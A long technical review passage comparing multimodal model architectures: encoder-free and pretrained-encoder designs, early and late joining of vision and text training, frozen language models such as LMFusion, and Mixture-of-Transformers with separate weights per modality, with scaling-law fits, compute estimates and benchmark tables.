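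The training curves of Chen and colleagues may explain why the head start matters most in small runs. Their encoder-free models improved slowly on image data at first, and then their loss dropped sharply. Since the loss covers only text, image tokens influence it only when text tokens attend to them, and text tokens rarely do so while the image tokens carry little useful information. A pretrained encoder supplies useful image vectors from the first step. The lack of such vectors would explain why an encoder with random weights gave no such advantage in the earlier study.

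How compute is counted also affects the comparison, because leaving out the encoder makes small encoder-based models appear to use less compute than they do. The encoder that Chen and colleagues used cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges every four patches into one image token. Each image token therefore requires four passes through about 0.4 billion weights, which is roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 1.6 billion. In most of the models they trained, the main transformer has fewer than 1.6 billion active parameters, so an image token uses more compute in the encoder than in the main transformer.

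When Chen and colleagues added this work in an appendix, the difference between the two loss exponents shrank from 0.078 to 0.016, with the encoder-free exponent still larger. They did not calculate a new crossing point, but noted that it must come before 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### What the encoder had already cost

Neither count includes the compute that Google spent on training SigLIP 2. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives a rough estimate. With 0.4 billion weights, 40 billion training images and an assumed 256 patches per image, the image encoder alone would have taken

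6 × (0.4 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) × 256 ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs

This estimate is 25 times the largest compute budget in Chen and colleagues' fit and four times the compute at which they predict the crossing. The true figure could differ considerably because the estimate leaves out compute for the text network that Google trained alongside the image encoder and for any training stages at other resolutions.

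The effect on the capability tax depends on how many models share this compute. The table below compares the two designs at equal loss, with the encoder-free model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs. Only the first row follows from the published fit. The other rows assume that the encoder-based model has a billion active parameters and that 40% of its tokens come from images, so the encoder adds 0.4 × 1.6 = 64% to the compute of the main transformer.

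| Compute counted (in 10²¹ FLOPs) | With encoder | Without encoder | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformer only | 0.62 | 1.0 | −38% |
| Plus the encoder's work during the run | 1.02 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Plus 1/100 of SigLIP 2's earlier training | 1.26 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Plus all of SigLIP 2's earlier training | about 26 | 1.0 | about 2,500% |

A developer whose compute budget had to cover running and updating the encoder could do slightly better than the second row by choosing a different model size. Even so, counting that compute may largely eliminate the saving from using a pretrained encoder.

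On the estimate most favourable to the encoder, it saves 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in a run of this size, so about 65 such runs would have to share SigLIP 2 before the total saving matched the compute used to train it. Larger runs would not reduce that number much, because the saving never exceeds about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per run on the fitted curves, as the encoder's relative advantage shrinks with larger compute budgets.

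Developers who download the encoder do gain the advantage. A laboratory that plans to train its own for a single model would need another reason, such as better results on perception or the possibility of reusing the encoder later.

### Raw pixels and frozen encoders

Tong and colleagues offer a third comparison, using models that both describe and generate images. They trained their transformer with several kinds of image input, always using 256 tokens per image. In one version, each token held the colour values of a 14-by-14-pixel patch. Other versions used a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, another frozen encoder trained on images without captions, or the compressed image codes that many image generators use.

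The raw-pixel version had the best text perplexity, though all the versions were close to one another and to a model trained on text alone. It scored below the versions with pretrained encoders on image questions, a gap the researchers describe as "comparatively narrow", and was further behind in the quality of the images it generated.

This experiment removes less of the separation than the comparison by Chen and colleagues, because its models have modality-specific FFNs by default. The raw-pixel version loses what the encoder had already learned but can still keep many weights that only image tokens use. That could help explain why its scores on image questions held up fairly well, although the experiment does not test this. The version with the encoder was also limited, because its encoder was frozen and could not adapt to the new training data.

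Freezing the encoder worked best, however, when Shukor and colleagues started from a pretrained encoder and language model. After fine-tuning, the model with the frozen encoder averaged 54.1% on image tasks, compared with 43.5% when the encoder was trained at the same learning rate as the rest of the model. Fast updates apparently destroyed some of what the encoder had learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues updated SigLIP 2 in every run, so their encoder-based results may depend on the learning rate they used for it. A better-tuned baseline would widen the encoder-based models' lead over the encoder-free ones.

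### How reliable the predicted crossing is

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, no encoder-free model matched its encoder-based counterpart on average multimodal loss. Their fitted loss curves cross at about six times the largest compute budget used in the fit. They tested the method on a shorter extrapolation, fitting the curves to budgets of up to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and predicting the loss at 10²¹. The prediction was off by 0.01% for the encoder-free design and 2.19% for the encoder-based one.

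Because the two curves are nearly parallel, even a 2% error in one curve's loss moves their crossing substantially. Their exponents differ by 0.078, so lowering one curve's loss above the floor by 1% moves the crossing by about 14%. If the encoder-based curve were wrong by 2.19%, the crossing would move by at least a third.

The published intervals reflect only part of this uncertainty. Leaving out one budget at a time put the crossing between 4.3 × 10²¹ and 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and changing the fitted floor by 10% in either direction gave 4.8 × 10²¹ to 9.0 × 10²¹. All of these calculations use the same type of curve, which makes a crossing unavoidable.

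Chen and colleagues give both designs the same floor E, on the grounds that both predict the same text. Two curves that fall towards a common floor with different exponents must meet somewhere:

C_cross = (K_free / K_based)^(1 / (γ_free − γ_based))

If the encoder-free design had a slightly higher floor, the curves could come close without crossing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably estimate a separate floor for each design from six points per design over a tenfold range of compute.

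The curves cannot be taken literally at every scale. Extended to 10²⁵ FLOPs, they imply that an encoder-based model would need almost seven times the compute of an encoder-free one, which is hard to believe when the two have nearly the same main transformer and the encoder is small. The gap may well close near the predicted budget and then stay close to zero. The results of Shukor and colleagues look more like this, with almost equal exponents and a difference that shrinks as models grow. Their largest models, at about 3.4 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, take around 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is already past the predicted crossing, though their encoders were trained from scratch.

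Benchmark scores are less favourable to encoder-free models than the loss. Chen and colleagues tested models of six sizes on 11 sets of image questions, after about 100 billion training tokens and with three solved examples before each question. The averages were:

| Active parameters (billions) | With encoder | Without encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 43.5 | 35.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.58 | 51.9 | 40.5 | 11.4 |
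| 0.92 | 55.2 | 44.1 | 11.1 |
| 1.0 | 53.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| 1.6 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 9.0 |
| 2.2 | 57.7 | 51.2 | 6.5 |

The largest encoder-free model scored slightly below an encoder-based model with 0.58 billion active parameters. Both had seen about the same number of tokens, so judging by scores, the encoder-free design needed nearly four times the compute in its main transformer, much more than the factor of 1.6 estimated from loss. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because these models are not the best size for their compute budgets and the smaller one also used compute to run its encoder. Still, a modest-looking gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in usable ability.

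The difference shrinks from the second size onwards, but the last decrease is uncertain. Between the two largest sizes, the encoder-based model's score fell by 8.8 points on TextVQA and by 7.2 on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without those two drops, which may be noise, the final difference would have been about 8 points.

Individual benchmark scores only partly match the losses by topic. At the largest size, the encoder-free model was 3 to 4 points behind on school science questions and scientific diagrams, in line with its good loss on such material. It was almost 12 points behind on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, although the gap in loss on charts was closing quickly. It trailed by a similar amount on scanned documents. These models had no instruction training. Such training might narrow some of the differences, because the benchmarks partly measure whether a model answers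 in the expected form.

The prediction also assumes that the encoder stays the same size. SigLIP 2 has about a sixth as many parameters as the main transformer uses for each token (2.4 billion). For MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, the share would be about 1%. A laboratory training a model of that size could use a larger encoder, or one trained on more images, and the model might then stay ahead of models without an encoder for longer.

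Chen and colleagues note that scaling the encoder as well would require a separate set of experiments. Shukor and colleagues did scale the encoder with the main transformer, and loss fell at almost the same rate as in models without an encoder. When they instead fixed the encoder at 0.3 billion parameters, the encoder-based models were behind at small sizes and caught up as the main transformer grew. Chen and colleagues found the reverse. The likely reason for the difference is that a fixed encoder uses much of a small model's compute when the count includes the encoder. No one has yet published an experiment that would resolve the disagreement by testing pretrained encoders of several sizes, counting all the compute, and using budgets beyond 10²² FLOPs.

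## Parts trained apart and joined later

Developers can start with a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model, which is usually much more expensive. Traditionally, they have trained the language model on text alone, attached an image encoder, and then continued training on images and text together. The alternative is to mix images into the training data from the first step. Most of the experiments below use the same pretrained encoder for both approaches, so the encoder cannot explain the differences between them.

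### How much text training helps with images

How much performance a model loses when its parts are joined late depends partly on what the separate text training contributed. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, by Seng Pei Liew, Teppei Suzuki and Seiya Tokui, estimates this contribution. The researchers trained language models on different amounts of text from educational web pages, then attached a SigLIP 2 encoder and trained the whole system further on either captioned images or web documents that contain images. Most of these models had about 0.3 billion parameters.

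They describe the resulting loss as

L = L₀ + A D^(−α) ± S

L₀ is the floor, and the second term shrinks with more data, as in an ordinary scaling law. S is a shift that appears when the training data change. D is an effective amount of data, which counts tokens of the same kind as the test data in full and multiplies all others by an exchange rate w:

D = D_same + w D_other

The fitted exchange rates are:

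| Test data | Other training data | Value of one token of the other data |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Plain text | 0.013 |
| Plain text | Captions | 0.438 |
| Web documents with images | Plain text | 1.34 |
| Plain text | Web documents with images | 0.765 |

By this estimate, a model needs about 77 text tokens to learn as much about predicting captions as it learns from one caption token. Training longer on text before adding images made almost no difference to caption loss. Web documents with images are mostly ordinary prose, so they and plain text are nearly interchangeable.

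Text training can still help with vision, despite the low rate for captions. A caption mostly names what is visible, while a question about an image may also require knowledge or reasoning. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han and colleagues found that added text helped on such questions in every category they tested.

The shift S depends on the mix of data after the images arrive. For captions, it is

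S = B Φ · kR / (kR + 1 − R)

where R is the share of captions in that mix, B is the largest possible shift, and k measures how strongly captions pull the model away from text. Φ starts at 0 and approaches 1 as training on the mix continues. The shift raises text loss and lowers caption loss. With the fitted values, a mix with 45% captions eventually raises text loss by about 0.06, and a mix with 78% captions raises it by about 0.20. The researchers fitted the text formula only up to 82% captions, because text loss rises far more steeply when almost no text is left.

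### The same data in a different order

If a developer has fixed amounts of text and captions, the effective amount of data D is the same in any order, and timing affects the loss only through S. Training longer on text alone leaves less text to mix with the captions, so R rises. Under this law, joining the parts later means finishing training on a mix with a higher share of captions.

Liew and colleagues tested the prediction with a budget of 56 billion tokens, about 45% of them from captioned images. These are the losses for most of their schedules:

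| Share of training before images | Captions in the rest | Caption loss, 0.3B | Text loss, 0.3B | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 7% | 48% | 1.142 | 3.419 | 0.960 | 3.036 |
| 29% | 63% | 1.098 | 3.457 | 0.930 | 3.079 |
| 43% | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 56% | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

As the law predicts, later joining lowered caption loss and raised text loss. The enormous text loss in the last row is a poor guide to normal practice, because that schedule has no text in its second phase and developers who adapt a language model usually keep some. The row above it, with 22% text in the second phase, is a fairer example of late joining. Its text perplexity is about 13% higher than the earliest schedule's in the smaller model and 14% higher in the larger one. On HellaSwag, which tests whether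 a model can pick the sensible way to continue a passage, the larger model scored 45.7%, compared with 48.6% under the earliest schedule.

The difference in caption loss between the earliest and latest schedules fell from 0.159 in the smaller model to 0.095 in the larger one. With the fairer late schedule, it fell from 0.100 to 0.063. In a separate fit across model sizes, the caption shift shrank with the square root of the number of parameters, while the text shift stayed nearly constant. Larger models would therefore gain less from joining late but lose about as much as smaller ones. The timing runs cover only two sizes, and the larger is tiny by current standards.

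Late joining has a meaningful advantage on captions at these sizes. Liew and colleagues estimate that the 1-billion-parameter model with early joining would need about 23 billion more caption tokens, or roughly 40% more training, to match the caption loss of the schedule that joins the parts latest. The smaller model would need 39 billion more. Late joining does worse on text. If the smaller late-joined model continued indefinitely on 78% captions, its text loss would fall only to about 3.45 under the fitted formula, still above the 3.41 that the early model had already reached. To close that gap, the developer would have to put more text back into the mix.

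The formula implies that this would work, since S depends on the current mix, but none of the timing runs had a third phase with more text. The runs also kept the learning rate constant, whereas developers normally lower it towards the end of training. In further experiments, Liew and colleagues found that lowering it recovered much of the text loss caused by caption-heavy training and narrowed the difference between early and late joining.

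Models with better caption loss did not reliably answer questions about images better. The researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions as statements and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability, which let them test models that had not learned to follow instructions. On MME, the 1-billion-parameter model scored between 70.6% and 71.2% with the four earliest schedules and 68.4% with the latest. The rewritten set has only 1,158 pairs of statements, so it could easily miss a gain of a point or two. On scanned documents, that model predicted correct answers better after late joining, with a perplexity of 2.67 for the fairer late schedule against 3.10 for the earliest. The smaller model showed no such trend.

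### Early joining in larger experiments

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI ran a similar comparison for *Kimi K2.5* (2026), with far fewer images in the data. Vision tokens make up 10% of the total in every run. The team either spread them over the whole of training or concentrated them in the last half or the last fifth:

| Test | Images from the start | Images in the last half | Images in the last fifth |
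|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vision tokens once images join | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

This is better evidence about ordinary late joining than Liew and colleagues' most extreme schedule, because half of the data in the last phase is still text. Early joining did best in five of the six categories and trailed by 0.1 points in the other. The table gives no error margins, and some differences are below one point, but those of more than four points in visual reasoning and reading text are harder to dismiss.

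Both studies found that late joining hurts text performance even when the amount of text is the same. They differ on vision, where late joining improved caption loss in one study but lowered benchmark scores in the other. One possible reason is that answering a question about an image also takes language ability, which Liew and colleagues suggest as an explanation for their own flat benchmark results. If late joining improves perception a little but weakens language, benchmark scores may stay flat or fall. The amount of image data may also matter, since captions made up almost half of the budget in one study and vision tokens a tenth in the other.

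Han and colleagues varied when vision training began in several ways, and only some of their comparisons hold the data fixed. In one set of runs, they trained each model on a trillion tokens, using only text for the first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion and an even mix of text and vision data for the rest. Most scores for understanding and generating images fell steadily as the text phase got longer, while language scores improved at first and then levelled off. But a longer text phase also meant less vision data, which fell from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion. A model trained on a fifth as much vision data should do worse on images whatever the order, so these runs cannot isolate the effect of timing.

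Another set of runs trained on each kind of data in a separate stage, in all six possible orders, with the proportions fixed at half text, a quarter image understanding and a quarter image generation. No order matched joint training on the visual tasks. Repeating earlier data at a rate of 12.5% helped only a little. However, strict stages are a harsher test than ordinary late joining, because a model that finishes with a long stage on one task may well forget the others.

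In their largest comparison, Han and colleagues trained two versions of their 13.5-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens each. One version, whose training data was half text, received images from the start, while the other received them only after 60% of training.

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity | 11.97 | 12.25 |
| Language tasks | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| Questions about images | 41.4% | 40.7% |
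| Image generation loss | 0.261 | 0.269 |

Early joining was slightly better on all four measures. The late model did slightly better on text recognition and charts, scoring 26.2% against the early model's 25.2%.

The paper says that both models received the same number of vision tokens, with the late model's packed more densely into the last 40% of training. These figures are inconsistent, because half of two trillion tokens is one trillion, while the last 40% has room for only 800 billion, even without any text. The late model's text perplexity is also too good for a final phase of only images and captions, judging by the collapse that Liew and colleagues observed. The late model was probably trained on fewer images and more text than the early model, which would explain part of its deficit on images and make its weaker language scores more surprising.

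### Whether a trained language model neglects images

Han and colleagues also examined the models' internals to find out why late joining might harm vision. This time they kept the amount of image data equal. They took language models trained on 0 to 800 billion text tokens and trained each for another 200 billion tokens, half text and half vision data. The feed-forward layers for image tokens started from random weights in every run, so any differences between these layers had to arise during this last stage.

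Han and colleagues then measured how active the image side of each model was. With longer text training, the image layers produced smaller outputs, both during training and afterwards. The vectors for the two markers that enclose an image in the token sequence were also smaller. When the model described an image, its text tokens directed less of their attention to the image tokens, especially in the middle and later layers. The researchers call this "vision laziness". They suggest that a strong language model can often predict what an image will show from the surrounding text, and so learns less from the image.

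The attention measurement is the most direct evidence for this explanation because it concerns how much the text draws on the image. The other findings could be explained in other ways. Image layers may contribute less when they are added to a network whose attention layers already work well. The smaller marker vectors could be a by-product of the optimiser, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The markers never occur in plain text, so their vectors may have been shrinking throughout the earlier text phase.

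All of these also measure activity. A model that attends less to an image may be missing information, or it may need less attention to extract the same information. Altering the image and measuring the effect, as Ge and colleagues did, would test more directly whether a late-joined model relies too much on language.

### How long the head start lasts

In the comparisons above with a fixed total budget, the late model's text training counts toward that budget. Shukor and colleagues considered the more common situation in which the language model already exists. They started some multimodal training runs from DCLM-1B, a language model trained on more than two trillion tokens, and others from random weights. The models that started from random weights caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents with images.

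This difference fits the exchange rates of Liew and colleagues. At 0.013 caption tokens per text token, two trillion text tokens are equivalent to 26 billion caption tokens. A model trained on the usual mixture of Shukor and colleagues, which is 45% captioned images, would process that many caption tokens after about 58 billion training tokens. The calculation applies a rate from one set of models and data to another, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, the rate helps explain why the advantage from earlier text training disappears quickly on captions and slowly on prose.

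The catch-up on plain text is more surprising. Plain text makes up only 10% of the usual mixture, so a trillion tokens include about 100 billion tokens of it, a twentieth of what DCLM-1B had already seen. The text inside web documents also helps, but the model starting from DCLM-1B has probably forgotten some of what it knew, which would partly explain why the other model caught up.

Shukor and colleagues conclude that training from scratch may be more efficient when the compute used to train the language model is counted. In their experiment, starting from a language model trained on more than two trillion text tokens gave an advantage that lasted for at most a trillion multimodal tokens. Training the language model only for this purpose would have wasted compute, but a developer who downloaded it would benefit in any run too short for the model trained from scratch to catch up.

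### Freezing the language model

A language model cannot forget what it has learned if its weights do not change. *LMFusion* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested freezing the weights of Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta. It gave every block a second set of weights for image tokens, copied from the originals, which made the model a Mixture-of-Transformers. It then froze the original weights and trained only the image weights on 380 million captioned pictures.

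For text without images, the adapted model therefore gives the same output as Llama-3, so anything a developer or inspector has learned about Llama-3's behaviour on such text still holds. When an image is present, text tokens can attend to it, and the output changes even though the text weights stay the same.

Shi and colleagues compared their model with Transfusion, a fully shared model of about the same size. Some of these researchers had earlier trained Transfusion from scratch on 250 billion text and 250 billion image tokens. CIDEr measures how closely a model's captions resemble those written by people.

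| Model | HellaSwag | CIDEr | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 60.0 | – | – |
| Transfusion | 51.0 | 32.0 | 14.4 |
| LMFusion, half of Transfusion's compute | 60.0 | 38.3 | 13.9 |
| LMFusion, the same compute | 60.0 | 38.4 | 14.0 |

LMFusion saves half of the compute because it needs no text data to preserve its language ability. This saving leaves out Llama-3's training on over 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is more than 30 times what Transfusion used. The lead on HellaSwag reflects this earlier training, so it is not evidence of which design learns better from the same data.

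The image results are more informative. Llama-3 was trained on far more text before its first image than any of the language models in the laziness experiments. If long text training seriously impaired the learning of images, LMFusion should have captioned them poorly, yet it did better than Transfusion throughout training. Copying the language model's weights for the image side may have helped, since the image layers of Han and colleagues started from random values. A fairer test would compare LMFusion with a model trained on images throughout 15 trillion tokens, which would be extremely expensive.

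Shi and colleagues also trained Llama-3 on images without separating or freezing any weights. Training all weights at the same learning rate substantially lowered the model's HellaSwag score. A lower learning rate for the text side protected the score but slowed image learning. Separate weights remove this conflict but nearly double the number of parameters to store. The same approach worked on LLaVA-NeXT, an existing model that could describe images but not generate them. The extended version had an FID score of 8.2, compared with Transfusion's best score of 8.7.

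The later *X-Fusion* (Mo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports the basic approach. It also kept a language model frozen and added a parallel set of weights for images. Training on image understanding improved the quality of generated images, which agrees with what Han and colleagues later observed.

Freezing also rules out any improvement that images might bring to language. After its pretraining, the Kimi Team trained K2.5 with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on tasks that require looking at images. Its scores on three text-only benchmarks rose:

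| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

A model with frozen text weights could not have made these gains. The published comparison covers only scores before and after training, so the same amount of reinforcement learning on text might have raised them just as much. The benefit may still be real, because good tasks with checkable answers are limited in number and images provide more of them.

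### When reuse pays

Whether these losses justify joint training depends mainly on whether a suitable language model already exists. In the Kimi experiment's schedule that adds visual data latest, the first 80% of tokens are pure text, so a developer who already has the resulting language model needs to train on only the remaining 20%. This takes about a fifth of the compute and produces a model roughly one to five points worse than a jointly trained one across the six categories. Many developers would accept that tradeoff, or use some of the saved compute for a longer second phase.

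A longer second phase might remove most of the disadvantage. In the fixed-budget experiments, joining late leaves only a short period for the images, with little text alongside them. A developer who reuses a language model is free to lengthen the second phase and use the same data mix as a joint run. Under the law of Liew and colleagues, the shift would then be about the same as in joint training. Because the model would also have its earlier text training, its loss should be no higher on either text or captions. Kimi K2.5's developers took a similar approach when they trained Kimi K2, a finished text model, on another 15 trillion mixed tokens.

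Vision laziness is the main reason to doubt this prediction, because it would mean that text training does lasting harm to how a model learns from images. The DCLM-1B comparison shows little sign of such harm. The models that started from random weights caught up, but Shukor and colleagues do not report that these models then took a clear lead. However, the comparison measured loss, and a model can have a low loss by guessing well from the text while making poor use of the image.

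A laboratory that has to train everything itself has less reason to join the parts late, because joining them early costs about the same and did better on most measures in the experiments of the Kimi Team and of Han and colleagues. Shi and colleagues point out that separate training lets teams develop language and vision in parallel. It also gives the laboratory a working text model before it has decided how to handle images. At the scale of Han and colleagues' largest runs, separate training lowered scores by about one point on language tasks and slightly less on questions about images.

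## Separate weights for each modality inside one transformer

LMFusion gave images their own weights to avoid degrading a pretrained language model. Developers can also separate weights in a model that learns text and images together from the start. All tokens pass through one transformer and exchange information through attention, but some of the weights that process a token depend on its modality.

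In direct comparisons at equal compute per token, models with separate weights for each modality have mostly learned faster than models that share all their weights, so separation has improved capability. But the models with separate weights also store more weights in total, which may explain part of the gain.

### Separate feed-forward layers

Suppose a model receives an image of 256 tokens followed by a question of 20 tokens. In the attention step, the same matrices compute a query, a key and a value for all 276 tokens, and every question token can attend to the whole image. The block then sorts the tokens by modality. It sends the 256 image tokens through one feed-forward layer and the 20 text tokens through another, and puts the results back in their original order. For token i of modality m:

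hᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(N(x))ᵢ

yᵢ = hᵢ + Fₘ(N(hᵢ))

N is a normalisation step that rescales each vector, and Fₘ is the feed-forward layer for modality m. The block needs no trained router because markers in the sequence show where each image begins and ends.

Each token still passes through only one feed-forward layer per block, so the design needs more storage but no more arithmetic per token. Based on the published dimensions, each block in the default model of Tong and colleagues has about 10 million attention weights, and each feed-forward layer has about 50 million weights. A second feed-forward layer in each of the 16 blocks adds 0.8 billion weights, which is the difference between the model's 1.5 billion active and 2.3 billion total parameters.

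The idea dates to at least 2021, when Microsoft researchers introduced VLMo, a model with shared attention and separate feed-forward layers for images, text and combinations of the two. Microsoft's BEiT-3 used the same arrangement at a larger scale in 2022. Both models handled tasks such as image search and answering questions about pictures. Zheng and colleagues call the separate layers modality-specific experts.

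### Separate attention and normalisation

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, separated the attention and normalisation weights as well. A Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT) block first computes each token's query, key and value with the matrices of its own modality:

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Qᵐ, kᵢ = xᵢ W_Kᵐ, vᵢ = xᵢ W_Vᵐ

It then puts all the tokens back in order and computes attention over the whole sequence:

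aᵢ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of a key, and the softmax turns the matches into attention weights. The result then passes through the output matrix, normalisation step and feed-forward layer for the token's own modality.

When a question token attends to an image token, its query comes from the text matrix and the image token's key comes from the image matrix. The two matrices have to learn during training to produce compatible vectors, or the match between query and key isn't useful. Each token's attention weights add up to one across image and text tokens together, so more attention to one modality leaves less for the other. The modalities share only the table that first turns tokens into vectors. A MoT with two modalities therefore stores nearly twice as many weights as a fully shared model with the same compute per token, and one with three modalities stores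 nearly three times as many. LMFusion uses this design, as does BAGEL, a later model that both describes and generates images.

### How much training compute MoT saved

Liang and colleagues trained MoT and fully shared models from random weights on the same data and recorded the fraction of training steps MoT needed to reach the shared model's final loss. Since a training step takes the same number of FLOPs in both designs, the capability tax is this fraction minus 1. If MoT needs 55.8% of the steps, the tax is 0.558 − 1, or about −44%.

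The largest models in each setting have 7 billion active parameters:

| Data | Loss compared | Compute MoT needed | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image tokens | Both modalities, held-out data | 55.8% | −44% |
| Text and image tokens | Images, training data | 34.8% | −65% |
| Text, image and speech tokens | Speech, held-out data | 37.2% | −63% |
| Text, image and speech tokens | Speech, training data | 22.9% | −77% |
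| Text tokens and diffusion images | Images, training data | 30% | −70% |
| Text tokens and diffusion images | Text | about 100% | about 0% |

The setting with text and image tokens follows Chameleon, an earlier Meta model that converts each image into 1,024 discrete tokens and predicts them one at a time, like words. About half of the 377 billion training tokens came from images. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, each 7-billion-parameter run took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, 16 times the budget at which Tong and colleagues compared joint and single-modality models. MoT saved compute on both modalities, but less on text than on images. On text, it needed 54.6% to 66.2% of the shared model's steps to reach the same training loss.

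For the speech experiments, Liang and colleagues converted recordings into 25 tokens per second and mixed speech data with the text and image data at a ratio of 1 to 6. MoT gained more on speech than on text or images, where its savings remained about the same. However, the speech collection held only about 15 billion tokens, including transcripts. If the ratio applies to tokens, the largest models were trained on the whole collection about three and a half times. A model with a full set of weights reserved for speech can memorise repeated recordings more easily, which may explain why the saving was larger on the training data than on held-out speech.

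The diffusion experiments follow Transfusion, predicting text token by token and generating images from noise. After 524 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter MoT had a CIDEr score of 40.6 on captions, compared with 31.5 for the shared model. It reached the shared model's final score in less than a third of the training. Its text loss was barely better than the shared model's.

These comparisons probably understate the savings on images. In the diffusion runs, the learning rate fell to 5% of its peak by the end of training, and lowering it usually reduces the loss. MoT matched the shared model's final image loss while its learning rate was still high. An MoT run planned to stop at that point would have lowered the learning rate sooner and probably ended with a lower loss.

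The savings also depended on how much data the models had for their size. Using models with 443 million active parameters, Liang and colleagues increased the batch size and total data 16-fold without changing the number of steps. The share of steps that MoT needed fell from 42.1% to 21.6% for images and from 75.7% to 50.9% for text. In the diffusion setting, they kept the data fixed and increased the model size. MoT needed 17.5% to 26.4% of the steps to match the image loss at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, and 30% at 7 billion. The advantage was larger when the model was small relative to its data, as one would expect if the modalities compete for limited capacity. Frontier models are much larger but also train on far more data, so their savings could be larger or smaller.

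### Savings in training time

A design that does less arithmetic can still lose time to extra data movement. On 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, MoT matched the shared model's image loss in 47.2% of the training time and its text loss in 75.6%. Matching the image loss took 34.8% of the steps, so each step apparently took about 36% longer than in the shared model, although the time and step figures come from runs on different numbers of GPUs.

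Sorting tokens by modality is one possible reason, because it makes the GPU wait for instructions from the main processor. Processing the modalities one after another can also leave part of the GPU idle when a batch contains few tokens of one modality. Liang and colleagues did not find that these overheads slowed their training. The larger number of weights may be a better explanation, because each GPU in their set-up stores only a fraction of the model and has to fetch the rest from the other GPUs during every step.

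Even with slower steps, separate weights reduce the time needed by 53% for images and 24% for text. The exact figures would change with other hardware and software.

### Which weights to separate

Liang and colleagues also separated the components one after another in models with 880 million active parameters. Separate feed-forward layers produced the largest improvement. Adding separate query, key and value matrices saved about another third of the compute for images and a tenth for text, measured on web documents that contain images. Separating the normalisation weights as well made almost no difference.

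Feed-forward layers may matter most because they perform most of the arithmetic in these models. Researchers also think these layers store much of what a transformer has learned, so giving each modality its own layers would keep knowledge about it separate.

With three modalities, developers can also let two of them share a set of weights. Liang and colleagues tested every pairing in models with 443 million active parameters. When text and images shared weights, both lost their improvement from MoT, while speech kept its improvement. When speech and images shared weights, image performance barely dropped but speech performance got worse. Text and speech both got worse when they shared weights. Speech made up only about a seventh of the data mixture, so the modality with less data seems to lose more from sharing.

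Tong and colleagues also measured the effect of separating the feed-forward layers alone. With the same data, token count and FLOPs, replacing shared layers with modality-specific ones lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised the DPG-Bench image score from 0.45 to 0.47. Text loss fell by about 0.05, roughly twice the difference they found between joint and text-only models. In a comparison with about a trillion training tokens, separate layers improved text prediction, image generation and answers to questions about images.

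The improvement on text seems to conflict with the diffusion results for MoT, because Tong and colleagues also used diffusion to generate images. Liang and colleagues suggest that training text and images with different objectives may already relieve some of the competition, but that would apply to both studies.

A difference between the shared baselines may help explain the conflict. In the diffusion runs of Liang and colleagues, an image network called a U-Net, with 0.27 billion weights, converts image patches into vectors for the transformer, so even their "fully shared" model has image-only weights. In the models of Tong and colleagues, a linear layer does this job, so the transformer does more of the image processing and may have more to gain from separation. This explanation works better for small models than for the one with 7 billion weights, where the U-Net is small by comparison.

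Almost all of this evidence comes from models that learn to generate images. Many multimodal models only produce text, and their training loss does not require them to reconstruct every detail of a picture. The gains in captioning and answering questions about images suggest that separate weights also help models understand images, but the savings of 65% or 70% apply to predicting images.

### Whether attention should be shared

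*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* recommends separate feed-forward layers but shared attention and normalisation. Han and colleagues compared several designs with single-modality models. To make the differences easier to see, they reused the simple data from their tests of task difficulty, with solid-colour images for the text results below and repeated letters for the image results. Negative values mean the joint model did better than the single-modality one.

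| Separate components | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | about 0 | about 0 |

Separating both the final normalisation and the feed-forward layers, but still sharing attention, also reduced the gains. Han and colleagues conclude that shared attention and normalisation let the modalities benefit from each other, and that separate feed-forward layers prevent interference between them.

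The result for feed-forward layers agrees with the other two studies. Separating these layers lowered perplexity by 0.483, about four times the chance variation of 0.12 estimated earlier for such runs. The difference between shared and separate attention is 0.166, only slightly above that estimate, so the conclusion about attention is less certain.

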